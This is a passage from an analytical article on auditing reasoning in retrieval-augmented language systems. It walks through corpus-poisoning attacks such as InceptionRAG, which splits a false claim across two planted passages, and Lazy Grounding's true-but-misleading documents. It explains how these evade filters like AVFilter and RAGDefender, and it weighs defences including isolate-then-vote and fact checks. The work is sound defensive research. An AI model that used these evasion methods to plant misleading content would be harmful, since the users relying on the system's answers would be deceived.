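# Auditing Multi-Step Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Language Systems

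## Retrieval-augmented systems and what a reasoning audit would check

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a language model works from passages that the system fetches from an outside collection when a user asks something. The collection may be a company's files, a library of medical papers, a copy of Wikipedia or the open web. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, give the usual reason for the design: training fixes what a model knows, so a model by itself lacks the information to answer questions about a client's files or yesterday's news, and it cannot point to the passage behind a correct answer. Retrieval helps with both problems and needs no retraining.

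Anyone who can add a document to a retrieval system's collection can put text in front of the model. Many defences filter passages by their wording or appearance and do not examine what the model infers from them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, showed that an attacker can split a falsehood across passages that each look harmless and leave the model to put it together. They concluded that the field needs defences capable of "auditing complex reasoning processes rather than merely filtering explicit content".

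A reasoning audit checks the steps, premises, and evidence a system used to derive an answer. Defenders may need one, but the case is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. Some simpler defence might still work where filters fail. The paper's own proposed defence has the model answer from each passage separately and then takes a vote, without checking the reasoning behind any answer. An audit might also be the right idea, but one that nobody can yet carry out reliably.

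### The pipeline

The simplest RAG system runs once, in a fixed order. Before any question arrives, an encoder turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the encoder embeds it too. A retriever compares the question's embedding with those of the documents and returns the *k* closest documents or passages. The system puts these into a prompt with the question, and the language model, acting as the generator, writes the answer.

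Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on such systems and defences for them, put this in two lines:

*R*(*q*, *D*) = the *k* documents *Dᵢ* in *D* with the highest σ(*E*(*q*), *E*(*Dᵢ*))

*y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*), *P*)

Here *q* is the question, *D* the collection, *E* the encoder, σ a measure of similarity, *F* the generator, *P* the standing instructions and *y* the answer. The first line selects passages by their similarity to the question without testing whether they are true, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

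The value of *k* is small. Zhang and colleagues used ten and earlier attack studies used five, although one of Zhang's collections held about 2.7 million passages. Working systems often add stages, such as rewriting the question before the search or re-ranking the results after it, but the generator still answers from a few texts selected by similarity score.

### A question that needs two passages

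A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires combining facts from two or more passages. The standard test set is *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which has about 113,000 question-answer pairs built from Wikipedia and identifies the sentences that support each answer. One of its questions, which *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* (2025) reprints with a worked solution, is how many episodes there are in the South Korean television series in which Ryu Hye-young played Bo-ra.

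The first hop identifies the series, *Reply 1988*, and the second finds its length, 20 episodes. Suppose the system holds one passage about the actress and her roles and another about the series and its run. The first passage doesn't give the episode count, and the second might not mention the actress, so the generator can get to 20 only by joining them through the title they share.

Finding the second passage is harder than using it. The question contains the names Ryu Hye-young and Bo-ra but not the show's title, so a search on the question's own words may well miss a passage about the show. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) described the same problem in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, using a question about the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The article on the ride does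 not mention the country, so a system has to work out that the manufacturer is Mack Rides and then search for that name.

Their remedy was to alternate between reasoning and retrieval. The model writes one sentence of reasoning, the system uses it as the next search query, and the model writes another sentence with the new passages in view. This repeats until an answer appears or the system reaches eight steps. With GPT-3, and with both methods limited to 15 paragraphs per question, alternating found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search across four datasets.

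Poison spread across several passages is hard to defend against. A defender could reject any answer that no single passage contains, but that rule would also reject the answer that *Reply 1988* has 20 episodes. Users want these systems to combine passages into conclusions that none of the passages states alone.

### Agentic RAG

In agentic RAG, the model searches repeatedly and writes each new query based on what it has read. Tang and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, in which the model itself must choose whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. This excludes any loop whose control flow a designer fixed in advance, such as the alternation just described, however many searches it runs.

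*Agentic-R* (2026) divides one turn of such a system into three parts. The model first writes a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which it works out what information is still missing. It then writes a query, and the retriever returns passages that are added to the model's context. When the model judges that it has enough information, it stops searching and answers. For the television question, turn one might search for Ryu Hye-young's roles, and turn two might use those results to search for the episode count of *Reply 1988*.

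Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of the field, formalise the loop as a decision process in which the agent has access only to what its searches return, not the whole collection. The agent keeps a working memory *M*, which initially holds only the question. Each search adds the returned passages to *M*, and each reasoning step adds its conclusion. The model chooses each action based on *M* and generates the final answer from the final contents of *M*.

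The third of those rules matters a good deal for auditing. A premise is a statement that a reasoning step takes as given, and in a single-pass system the premises mostly come straight from passages. In the loop, a conclusion from turn one is stored in memory with the passages and can serve as a premise in turn four. If a planted passage made that conclusion false, the error carries over into later steps and queries, and those queries may fetch passages that the system would not otherwise have retrieved. An auditor who looks only at the last prompt and the answer can miss where the error arose. The record to ask for is the trajectory, meaning all the agent's searches, the pages it read, its intermediate statements and its final answer. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, and Tran and colleagues point out that poisoned content that reaches this memory can affect later questions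 too.

### The attacker, and how to count successes

Corpus poisoning means planting documents in the collection, or on the web where the system will find them, so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose. From here on, we assume the attacker can add documents but cannot alter the model. Zhang and colleagues describe one such attacker, who picks a set of questions and a false answer for each, then inserts a few documents into an almost entirely clean collection. The attacker cannot edit or delete existing documents or see inside the retriever or the generator, but can send questions to the system and read the replies. Poisoning is easy where a collection draws on Wikipedia or public forums, since anyone can post there, and harder in a closed archive such as a firm's own contracts.

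The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. If the system gives the planted answer on 80 of 100 targeted questions, the rate is 80 percent, roughly what Zhang and colleagues report for their attack on undefended systems.

Attack success rate counts only the wrong answers the attacker intended, so a defence that makes the system give a different wrong answer looks successful. A system that refuses every question also scores zero, the best possible result. The rate therefore means little unless it is reported with accuracy on ordinary, unpoisoned questions.

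Papers also define a successful attack differently. In its formal threat model, *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) counts a poisoning attack as successful if the retriever returns at least one planted document, whatever the generator then does with it. An attack that needs two passages would therefore count as successful even if the retriever returned only one and the answer was still correct.

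### Three things an audit could check

"Auditing reasoning" could mean at least three different checks, and a system can pass two of them while failing the third.

A reasoning step is valid if it follows from its premises. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, distinguishes validity from groundedness, which is agreement with the supplied information, using the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the supplied text says he died in 1955. It is invalid if the text gives only his birth in 1879 and his age at death, 76, because 1965 does not follow from those facts.

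A soundness check tests whether the premises are true and have independent support. (In logic, a sound argument must also be valid, but the audit checks validity separately.) Groundedness can't replace this check in a RAG system, because a step that repeats a planted passage word for word is grounded in the retrieved text even if the passage is false. Two passages that agree don't count as independent support if the same person planted both.

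Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace or a citation reflects what produced the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose a simple test, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. If the answer doesn't change, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Tang and colleagues note that citations have the same problem, because a model may attach an accurate source to a claim it had already learned.

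The television question can show each property failing while the other two hold.

| What fails | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Ryu Hye-young acted in *Reply 1988*, which has 20 episodes, so the series in which she played Bo-ra has 20. | Both premises are true, but neither one connects Bo-ra with *Reply 1988*. |
| Soundness | She played Bo-ra in *Reply 1988*, which has 16 episodes, so the answer is 16. | The conclusion follows, but the figure of 16 comes from a planted passage. |
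| Faithfulness | She played Bo-ra in *Reply 1988*, which has 20 episodes, so the answer is 20. | Every statement is correct, but the model had memorised the answer and would have given it whatever it wrote here. |

In the first and third rows the final answer is right, so checking only the answers would reveal nothing wrong. Such cases are fairly common in mathematics. The same survey cites a 2024 benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8 percent for a set of olympiad problems.

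Poison spread across several passages mostly belongs in the second row. The model reads false premises, draws a conclusion that follows from them, and may report both accurately. An audit that checked only the steps would approve the result, which is a serious problem for anyone who takes Zhang and colleagues' conclusion to mean only "check the logic". Auditors also have to check the premises against something other than the passages that supplied them.

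The other two checks still matter. A validity check can catch a model that treats two similar names as the same thing when no passage supports doing so. A faithfulness check tests whether the trace shows the premises that produced the answer. If a planted passage drove the answer but the trace mentions only harmless ones, even a careful check of every premise in the trace will clear the answer. Experiments so far disagree on how far auditors can rely on real traces to show what drove an answer.

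### Who can see what

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can inspect the model's internals and whether they know the data it was trained on or retrieves from. Auditors can be classified the same way, and the three obvious candidates each fall into a different category.

The model provider, the company that trained the model and usually hosts it, is best placed to test faithfulness because it has the weights, the internal activations and the whole reasoning trace. But when another firm has built the retrieval system, the provider sees only the passages that arrive in the prompt. It cannot judge soundness well because it cannot see the rest of the collection and usually has no record of who added a passage or when.

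The deployer, the organisation that runs the question-answering system, can by contrast look up where a document came from, how high the retriever scored it and which documents narrowly missed being retrieved. It can also log whole trajectories and rerun a question with one passage removed. If it rents a closed model, though, it receives only text, including as much of the trace as the provider chooses to release. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this limit and comes closest to seeing everything. One that searches the open web loses some of its advantage, because it no longer controls the collection or knows much about who wrote the documents in it.

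An outside reviewer might be a regulator, an academic or a customer's security team. Nwadike and colleagues observe that external researchers do not get weights or activations for many frontier systems, which is a large part of their case for evaluating written traces. A reviewer who obtains trajectory logs from the deployer can check whether the steps are valid and look up the premises elsewhere. To test faithfulness, the reviewer must also be able to change something and run the system again. A reviewer who has no arrangement with the deployer can only ask questions and read the answers and citations. The attacker has about the same access but also knows which documents are planted.

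## Poison spread across passages, and why content filters miss it

Suppose a user asks which country won the 2018 World Cup, and an attacker wants the system to answer Argentina. The obvious method is to plant a passage that says so, but such a passage is fairly easy to find because it puts the false answer next to the words of the question and contradicts every accurate passage that names France. Zhang and colleagues, who give this example, designed InceptionRAG to avoid both problems.

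The attacker plants two passages. One gives Argentina as the winner of the 2016 Olympics. The other claims that the same national team won the 2016 Olympics and the 2018 World Cup, and leaves the team unnamed. The Olympics act as a proxy entity, a stand-in that resembles the real subject and has the same kind of attribute. A model that reads both passages can then reason as follows:

winner(2016 Olympics) = Argentina

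winner(2018 World Cup) = winner(2016 Olympics)

therefore winner(2018 World Cup) = Argentina

The first line comes from the attribute passage and the second from the bridge passage. The inference is valid, but both premises are false (Brazil won the men's Olympic football in 2016). Neither passage contains the false answer, that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup.

The planted passages in the paper's worked examples look more suspicious than this outline suggests. Each repeats the target question, which helps the retriever find it, and carries a label that marks the passage as authoritative or the two subjects as identical. A human editor would probably notice these features. "Harmless in isolation" describes the passages' claims about the question's subject better than their appearance.

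### How often it works

Zhang and colleagues used three question sets. HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ) draw on Wikipedia, while MS-MARCO draws on web documents found through Bing. For each question, the system retrieved ten passages, two of them planted by the attacker. With Gemini-2.0-Flash as the generator and no defence, the attack succeeded on 88.0 percent of targeted questions from NQ, 90.3 percent from HotpotQA and 83.3 percent from MS-MARCO. The best of three older attacks, also limited to two passages, reached 55.3, 80.0 and 51.3 percent, respectively.

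The attack needs two planted passages in the same prompt, and the retriever rarely missed either one. Both ranked in the top ten for every NQ and HotpotQA question and for 95 percent of MS-MARCO questions, and rewording the questions made almost no difference. The researchers counted successes by matching text strings, which can mislead, but human judges' results were within five percentage points of that count on each dataset.

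### What the five filters look for

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against five defences that remove suspicious passages before the model writes its final answer. The defences use quite different signals, which explains most of the results.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) introduces **AVFilter**. As a language model writes each word of an answer, it assigns attention weights to the words it has already read. The filter adds up the weights from the answer to each passage and rescales these totals into scores that sum to 100. If one or two planted passages override a clean majority, they should attract far more than their share of attention. While the variance of the scores exceeds a threshold, the filter removes the top-scoring passage and recalculates. It removes at most as many passages as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted.

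Splitting the claim helps the attacker. Suppose there are ten passages and AVFilter uses the threshold of 26.2 that Choudhary and colleagues used. If one planted passage draws 30 percent of the attention and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is about 44 and the filter acts. If two planted passages draw 15 percent each and the other eight share the rest equally, the variance is about 6 and the filter removes nothing. In the original tests, with one planted passage in ten, AVFilter cut the success rate of existing attacks to around 5 or 6 percent on average. Choudhary and colleagues also designed attacks to evade it, and these succeeded up to 35 percent of the time, though they required a very large amount of computation.

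**FilterRAG**, which Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counts words. A small model reads the question with one passage and writes an answer. The filter then computes

density = (occurrences in the passage of words similar to those in the question or that answer) ÷ (number of distinct words in the passage)

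and by default drops any passage that scores 0.2 or more. The reasoning is that an attacker has to pack in words from the question to get a passage retrieved, and words from the false answer to get it believed. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, the filter cut the success of an attack called PoisonedRAG from 94 percent to 8.2 percent. The attacker's answers turned up 8.0 percent of the time with no poison at all, so almost nothing of the attack was left. Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter against PoisonedRAG only. The two InceptionRAG passages divide up the words it counts, since the bridge passage leaves out the false answer and the attribute passage describes a different subject.

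**ReliabilityRAG**, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), looks for contradictions between passages. The model answers the question once from each passage alone, and a second model, trained to judge whether two statements conflict, compares every pair of answers. The defence then keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict with one another. If two sets tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. Shen and colleagues prove that if the conflict judge makes no mistakes and the attacker controls fewer than half the passages, this set consists of exactly the clean ones. They also prove a weaker result for an imperfect judge when the attacker controls up to a fifth of a large retrieved set.

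Two passages in ten is a fifth, so InceptionRAG stays within the attacker budget of both theorems. What it breaks is a different assumption, that a planted passage leads to an answer that conflicts with the clean ones. Consider three statements:

1. Argentina won the 2016 Olympics.
2. The same team won the 2016 Olympics and the 2018 World Cup.
3. France won the 2018 World Cup.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, so a graph of pairwise conflicts would have no edges here, however accurate the judge is. Zhang and colleagues say their version of this defence compares the passages themselves, whereas Shen and colleagues compare the answers drawn from them. The test may therefore not fairly evaluate the original, but checking only pairs is a problem for both versions.

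**RAGForensics** has a language model judge whether each passage is likely to cause a wrong answer. Its designers meant it for cleaning a database after an attack, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to run on each question. **RAGDefender** assumes that planted passages resemble one another because they all promote the same claim. It estimates how many passages were planted, finds the most similar pairs, and removes the passages that appear most often in those pairs.

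Each cell in the table shows InceptionRAG's success rate in percent, followed by the highest rate among the three older attacks for that cell.

| Filter | Signal | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.0 / 55.3 | 90.3 / 80.0 | 83.3 / 51.3 |
| AVFilter | Attention from the answer to each passage | 72.3 / 16.7 | 75.3 / 49.0 | 60.0 / 36.7 |
| ReliabilityRAG | Contradictions between pairs | 56.5 / 32.0 | 78.6 / 65.0 | 76.0 / 49.6 |
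| RAGForensics | A model's verdict on each passage | 48.0 / 9.6 | 51.0 / 14.4 | 54.0 / 10.0 |
| FilterRAG | Density of question and answer words | 40.6 / 23.3 | 15.3 / 32.0 | 57.0 / 37.0 |
| RAGDefender | Similarity between passages | 28.9 / 20.1 | 24.4 / 22.0 | 42.3 / 25.0 |

The results for RAGForensics, a judge that reads one passage at a time, show most clearly that splitting a claim across passages helps an attack evade detection. Among attempts that succeeded with no defence, RAGForensics stopped at least 70 percent for each of the older attacks but only about 45 percent for InceptionRAG, which splits its claim.

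The RAGDefender results are evidence against the paper's conclusion. The defense cut InceptionRAG's success rate to between 24 and 42 percent, and on HotpotQA InceptionRAG did barely better than the older attacks. This makes sense because the two planted passages must share the proxy's name for the model to connect them, and they also repeat the same question. A filter that compares passages with each other can detect this similarity without examining any reasoning.

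FilterRAG did even better on HotpotQA, where it cut attack success to 15.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planted passages' extra logical structure makes them stand out more in a dataset that is already multi-hop. A simpler explanation may be enough, since HotpotQA questions tend to be long, the planted passages repeat them in full, and FilterRAG counts question words.

It is hard to tell how far a defender could rely on these two filters. Unpoisoned passages that answer a multi-hop question also share names, as the passages about Ryu Hye-young and *Reply 1988* do, so RAGDefender might well remove them. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy on unpoisoned questions for any of the five filters, so the low rates could come from throwing away too much. They also let the attacker try new wording when a filter such as AVFilter blocked the attack. An attacker who set out to make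 the two passages look less alike might beat RAGDefender more often than the table shows. On the defender's side, nobody tried running two of the filters together.

### What the logic does by itself

The high undefended rates depend on the added labels as well as on splitting the poison across two passages. When Zhang and colleagues removed the labels and left only the attribute and bridge passages, success on Gemini-2.0-Flash fell to 42.0 percent on NQ, 66.0 percent on HotpotQA and 40.0 percent on MS-MARCO. The attack is still serious at these rates, so a defender who stripped out every claim of authority would still face much of the problem.

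The rest of the success comes largely from repeated attempts. The full attack can query the system up to 25 times for each target question and keep a version that works. With one fixed pair of labels for all questions, success was 50.0, 65.0 and 22.0 percent, which on average is no better than using no labels. The MS-MARCO figure is doubtful, because a separate breakdown of successes in the paper implies something nearer 43 percent. The headline rates therefore describe an attacker who can test versions against the live system. Most successes came on the first query, but choosing the labels beforehand took about 4,000 queries. A deployer that logs queries might notice thousands of questions on a few dozen topics, some with odd passages pasted in.

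### Are better reasoners easier to fool?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their model comparison that stronger reasoning makes a system more vulnerable. This is plausible, since a model that can't combine two passages can't be misled by an attack that requires it to. On NQ, the attack succeeded on 88.0 percent of questions with Gemini-2.0-Flash and 46.0 percent with Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model.

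These two models differ in nearly everything, though, including their size, their training data and how well they follow instructions in a long prompt. Llama-2-7B could resist the attack because it reasons badly, or because it loses track of a detail among ten passages. The larger models make a better comparison, and their results don't fit the claim well. Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning, built to reason before answering, scored below Gemini-2.0-Flash on all three question sets and at most 3.3 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo, a far weaker model. Without the added labels, the averages over the three sets were 43 percent for GPT-3.5, 46 for Grok and 49 for Gemini, and no model scored highest on every set.

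The models also had little chance to use their reasoning against the attack, because the researchers told them to answer from the context and capped their output at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. A careful reader of all ten passages could notice that the deduction gives Argentina while another passage gives France, and good reasoning should make that more likely. Separating the two effects would require running the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, or comparing several sizes from one family. It would also require newer models, since Llama 2 dates from 2023, Gemini 2.0 Flash is nearly two years old, and developers have replaced both several times.

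### Weak evidence that adds up

InceptionRAG relies on the model to carry out a deduction. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) describes an attack that instead plants five short documents per question, each mostly ordinary text with a small part that favours the false answer. One document might present details selectively, and another might mention the false claim as if it were familiar background. The documents don't form a chain, so the model has nothing to deduce and simply receives several sources that favour the same answer.

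They ran this in 108 configurations, one for each combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths (two, three or five documents), three database arrangements and two generators. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the attack success rate, with the others held constant.

| Change | Effect on attack success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adding a second, clean database | −8.4 |
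| Poisoning that second database as well | +11.0 |
| Retrieving five documents instead of two | +7.6 |
| Using a graph-based retriever instead of keyword search | −6.4 |
| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |

A second database helps only if the attacker can't plant documents in it. When both databases are poisoned, the first two effects roughly cancel, leaving the defender slightly worse off than with one poisoned database. A designer might retrieve more documents to give the model more information, but this also makes it more likely that several planted ones arrive together. The gap between the two generators has some bearing on the claim about stronger models. Because gpt-oss-120b declined to answer less often, Pereira and colleagues link the gap to willingness to answer, which is a different trait from skill at deduction.

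To measure how visible the planted documents were, they invented a score. Each sentence earns points for signs of poisoning: 45 for stating the false claim, up to 35 more if it also contains key terms from the question, and smaller amounts for such things as instructions to the model, claims of authority or repeated keywords. The total for a sentence can't exceed 100, and a sentence with 70 or more counts as poisoned. The score for the document is then

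Δ = 0.45 × (percentage of sentences that count as poisoned) + 0.35 × (mean sentence score) + 0.20 × (highest sentence score)

and a document below 30 counts as normal. Take a document of five sentences whose last sentence states the false claim and earns 45 points, while the others earn none. No sentence reaches 70, the mean is 9 and the maximum is 45, so Δ is 0 + 3.15 + 9, or about 12. The document passes easily even though it contains the lie.

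Most of the distributed material scored as normal, while far less of the material from an earlier, more direct attack did. This is weak evidence that real filters would miss distributed poison. The score rises when poison is concentrated, and the attack works by diluting it, so the result is true almost by definition. Calculating the score also requires the correct answer and the attacker's answer, and a real filter would have neither. Pereira and colleagues didn't test their documents against any existing filter. RAGDefender, for example, looks for groups of similar passages, so it might detect five documents that favour the same answer to one question.

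An attacker can also put all the poison in one document. Pereira and colleagues describe work by Chang and colleagues in which a single planted document sets out a complete chain of evidence for a multi-hop question, with signs of authority, so the model doesn't have to connect the steps itself. Because the false answer appears in the text, a filter could catch it. But an auditor who checks only whether the answer follows from the retrieved evidence would find no fault, because the attacker wrote the steps to support that answer.

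### True passages about a different question

All the attacks so far plant something false or slanted. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a separate team from the one behind InceptionRAG) showed that true documents can also mislead a system. For example, at the 2017 Academy Awards the presenters mistakenly announced *La La Land* as Best Picture, and the award went to *Moonlight*. A page saying that *La La Land* was announced first is accurate, but an agent asked for the official winner may find that page and answer *La La Land*.

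To produce such cases systematically, the researchers rewrote each benchmark question, keeping most of its wording but changing the correct answer. They added documents that truthfully answered the rewritten question and asked the agent the original one. The test covered three models on four benchmarks, with 100 questions per benchmark and three runs of each. For the benchmarks that use web search, they mixed the documents into real Google results in a simulation and published nothing.

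Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3 to 52.0 percent, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the XBench search benchmark. In every combination, the agents sometimes gave the answer to the rewritten question. These effects are much smaller than InceptionRAG's, but this attack uses no false statements.

One combination of model and benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp+, improved from 43.0 to 52.3 percent with the added documents. In at least one case, the model used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one. This makes filtering harder to justify, because removing the misleading documents would sometimes remove useful evidence.

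Gemini 3 Flash also did well on XBench. Its accuracy without the added documents was close to Tongyi's, but adding them lowered it by only 3.3 points. In a sample of 100 questions, snippets of the added documents appeared in both models' search results every time. Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. Much of the difference may therefore arise when the agents choose what to read, before they reason about the content.

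Sometimes a planted document causes a wrong answer other than the one it contains. In one case the question asked for a compound's identification number in a chemical database, and the added document gave a molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi recognised that this was the wrong kind of number, but still searched for a compound with that weight and returned the identification number of an unrelated substance. Attack success rate would not count this as a success, although the document caused the error. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to redirect searches.

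### Judging the request and the page together

A middle option between filtering passages and auditing reasoning is to judge each passage against the request. A passage about the first film announced is fine in general but wrong for a question about the official winner. A filter that checks the passage and the request together might detect the mismatch.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested this kind of filter on a different problem, agents that help with harmful requests after reading a web page. They had Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, judge each request together with the retrieved page. It blocked 86.1 percent of 577 harmful pairs and none of 488 benign ones.

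But the filter was responding almost entirely to the request. Llama Guard flagged 97.1 percent of the same requests with no page attached, so adding the page lowered the detection rate. When Nawal and colleagues kept the pages and replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise, the filter blocked only 35.0 percent, compared with the 45.6 percent it flagged from the pages alone.

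Only the neutral condition resembles corpus poisoning. A user's question about the World Cup isn't suspicious, so a filter that relies on the request has no sign of the poison there. Llama Guard is also meant to detect dangerous content, and a wrong football result isn't dangerous. A filter trained to detect evidence that doesn't fit the question might do better, but nobody in these studies built one.

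Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested a similar approach, with the agent itself as the judge. They instructed GPT-5 mini to keep the exact conditions of the question fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. On XBench, the share of runs that ended in the planted neighbouring answer fell from 20.7 to 14.3 percent. Accuracy with the misleading documents present rose only from 52.0 to 53.7 percent, so many of the runs that avoided the planted answer must have ended in another wrong answer.

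A filter that judges each passage separately against the question has a more basic limit against InceptionRAG. The attribute passage looks merely irrelevant to the World Cup question, and the bridge passage looks like trivia. To detect the attack, the filter would have to read the question with all ten passages and work out what follows from them, which amounts to auditing the reasoning.

### What a fact check could catch

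The premises in an InceptionRAG attack are false statements in plain text, although Zhang and colleagues describe the poison as lying in the interaction between documents and not in the documents themselves. Their description fits only the final answer. A reader can defeat the attack on the World Cup question by looking up the 2016 Olympic football final, in which Brazil beat Germany. None of the five filters compares a passage with an outside reference. RAGForensics comes nearest, since its judging model can draw on what it learned in training, but that model looks for passages likely to cause a wrong answer, and a passage about the Olympics doesn't look like one.

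Fact-checking would also be difficult when a passage describes something invented. In another of the paper's examples, the question is how many episodes are in a season of the television drama *Chicago Fire*, and the proxy is an invented series called *Seattle Fire*. A fact checker would find nothing to confirm or contradict a claim about the invented series, so someone would have to decide whether unconfirmed claims fail the check. Rejecting them might be reasonable for a system that searches Wikipedia, but a law firm that searches its own files would lose most of its true documents, because no outside source confirms them either.

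Checking the bridge passage is also circular. To verify that the same team won both tournaments, the checker must find out who won the World Cup, which is the question the user asked. If the checker had a trustworthy way to find that out, the system could have used it to answer the user. The Olympics claim in the attribute passage is the better one to check because it avoids this problem.

Checking every claim is also a lot of work. Ten passages may contain a hundred separate claims, and the answer depends on two of them. A good practical reason to audit reasoning even against InceptionRAG is that knowing which premises the model used leaves the defender with a manageable number to check. Other defences would take less work. A system could give more weight to an answer that some passage states outright than to one it had to derive, which would favour France whenever a clean passage names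 it. The paper's own voting defence, HODOR, is another option. Both would do badly on honest multi-hop questions such as the one about *Reply 1988*.

None of this helps with the true documents in *Lazy Grounding*. Every statement in them would pass a fact check, and tracing their source would reveal nothing dishonest. The error is in the step from "this film was announced first" to "this film won", and a defender can find it only by asking whether the evidence supports the answer to the question the user actually asked. Checking the steps alone could catch this mistake, but InceptionRAG would pass that check.

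## Defences that work without inspecting the reasoning

InceptionRAG works only if the model reads both planted passages together. A defender can therefore stop it by having the model read each passage separately, without judging which passages are suspicious or whether a deduction is sound. Other defences withhold the documents' wording from the model that writes the answer, admit only documents with a known author, or train the model on attacks. If one of these defences blocked attacks split across passages with tolerable drawbacks, few deployers would need to audit the model's reasoning.

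### Answering from each passage alone

Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced the isolate-then-aggregate method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). Their system, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved passages into non-overlapping groups, has the model answer the question separately from each group, and combines the answers. With one passage per group, a planted passage can affect only one of those answers.

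Counting matching answers isn't enough to combine them, because the model can word the same answer differently. Asked for the highest mountain, it might write "Mount Everest" from one passage and "Sagarmatha" from another, and a simple count would treat these as different answers. One version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, discards those that appear in too few, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. The other version merges the model's word-by-word predictions from the different groups of passages as it writes.

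The method's main attraction is that it permits proofs. Suppose the answers are short enough to count, and the leading answer is *M* votes ahead of the next. Each planted passage can push one clean passage out of the top ten, so it can cost the leader one vote and give a rival one. The leader therefore survives *m* planted passages if

*M* > 2*m*

If seven of ten passages give France and none gives another country, three planted passages cannot change the answer, whatever the attacker writes in them. RobustRAG's certificates are more complicated, and Xiang and colleagues can issue them only for some questions. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues propose a different aggregation rule with its own guarantee. They argue that earlier defences become unreliable when the model knows little about the retrieved content.

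HODOR, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their attack, puts each passage in its own group and takes a majority vote. The table shows HODOR applied to the World Cup question and the question about Ryu Hye-young's television series, with ten invented passages for each.

| Question | Passage | Answer from that passage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2018 World Cup? | Four reports of the final | France |
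| | Four articles on other tournaments | Don't know |
| | Planted: Argentina won the 2016 Olympics | Don't know |
| | Planted: the same team won both | Don't know |
| How many episodes are in the series in which Ryu Hye-young played Bo-ra? | One on the actress, which names *Reply 1988* | Don't know |
| | One on *Reply 1988*, which gives 20 episodes | Don't know |
| | Eight on other Korean dramas | Don't know |

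France wins by four votes to none. A model might mistakenly answer Argentina from the first planted passage, but that one vote wouldn't change the result. The television question gets no votes, because nothing in the passage with the number links it to the actress.

The honest pair and the planted pair have the same structure, so a defence that keeps passages apart blocks both. Putting passages in larger groups doesn't help either. If the defender splits ten passages at random into five pairs, the two passages behind the television answer have a one-in-nine chance of being paired with each other, and so do the attacker's two.

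As one would expect from this example, Zhang and colleagues found that HODOR lowered attack success across the datasets and models they tried but markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA.

RobustRAG is also more vulnerable to ordinary poison on such questions. Choudhary and colleagues tested it with one planted passage in ten, on 100 questions from each dataset. Against the keyword version, attacks succeeded on 15.8 to 25 percent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 4.8 to 10 percent of NQ questions. They attribute the difference to isolation, which prevents RobustRAG from combining information across passages. Because no clean passage can answer a two-hop question alone, a planted passage that states the whole false answer can win unopposed. In the television example, a single passage saying that the series in which Ryu Hye-young played Bo-ra has 16 episodes would win by one vote to none. Isolation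 therefore protects multi-hop questions from split poison but leaves them fairly exposed to ordinary poison, though attack success rates were far higher with no defence, at 58 to 90 percent.

On unpoisoned HotpotQA questions, the keyword version raised accuracy from 51 to 59 percent with Mistral-7B and from 36 to 43 percent with Llama 2, and left it about the same with GPT-4o. The version that merges predictions lowered accuracy by ten points with each of the two models tested. The keyword version may do better because it brings together words from different passages before the model writes its final answer, so the model can connect them. If so, the model could also connect the two halves of a planted inference, but this is a guess because Zhang and colleagues didn't run their attack against RobustRAG.

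A deployer could also combine isolation with a filter. When Choudhary and colleagues ran AVFilter first and then the keyword version of RobustRAG on the remaining passages, attack success averaged 1.22 percent. Those tests used one planted passage per question and no multi-hop dataset, so they provide little evidence about poison split across passages.

### Passing on claims instead of text

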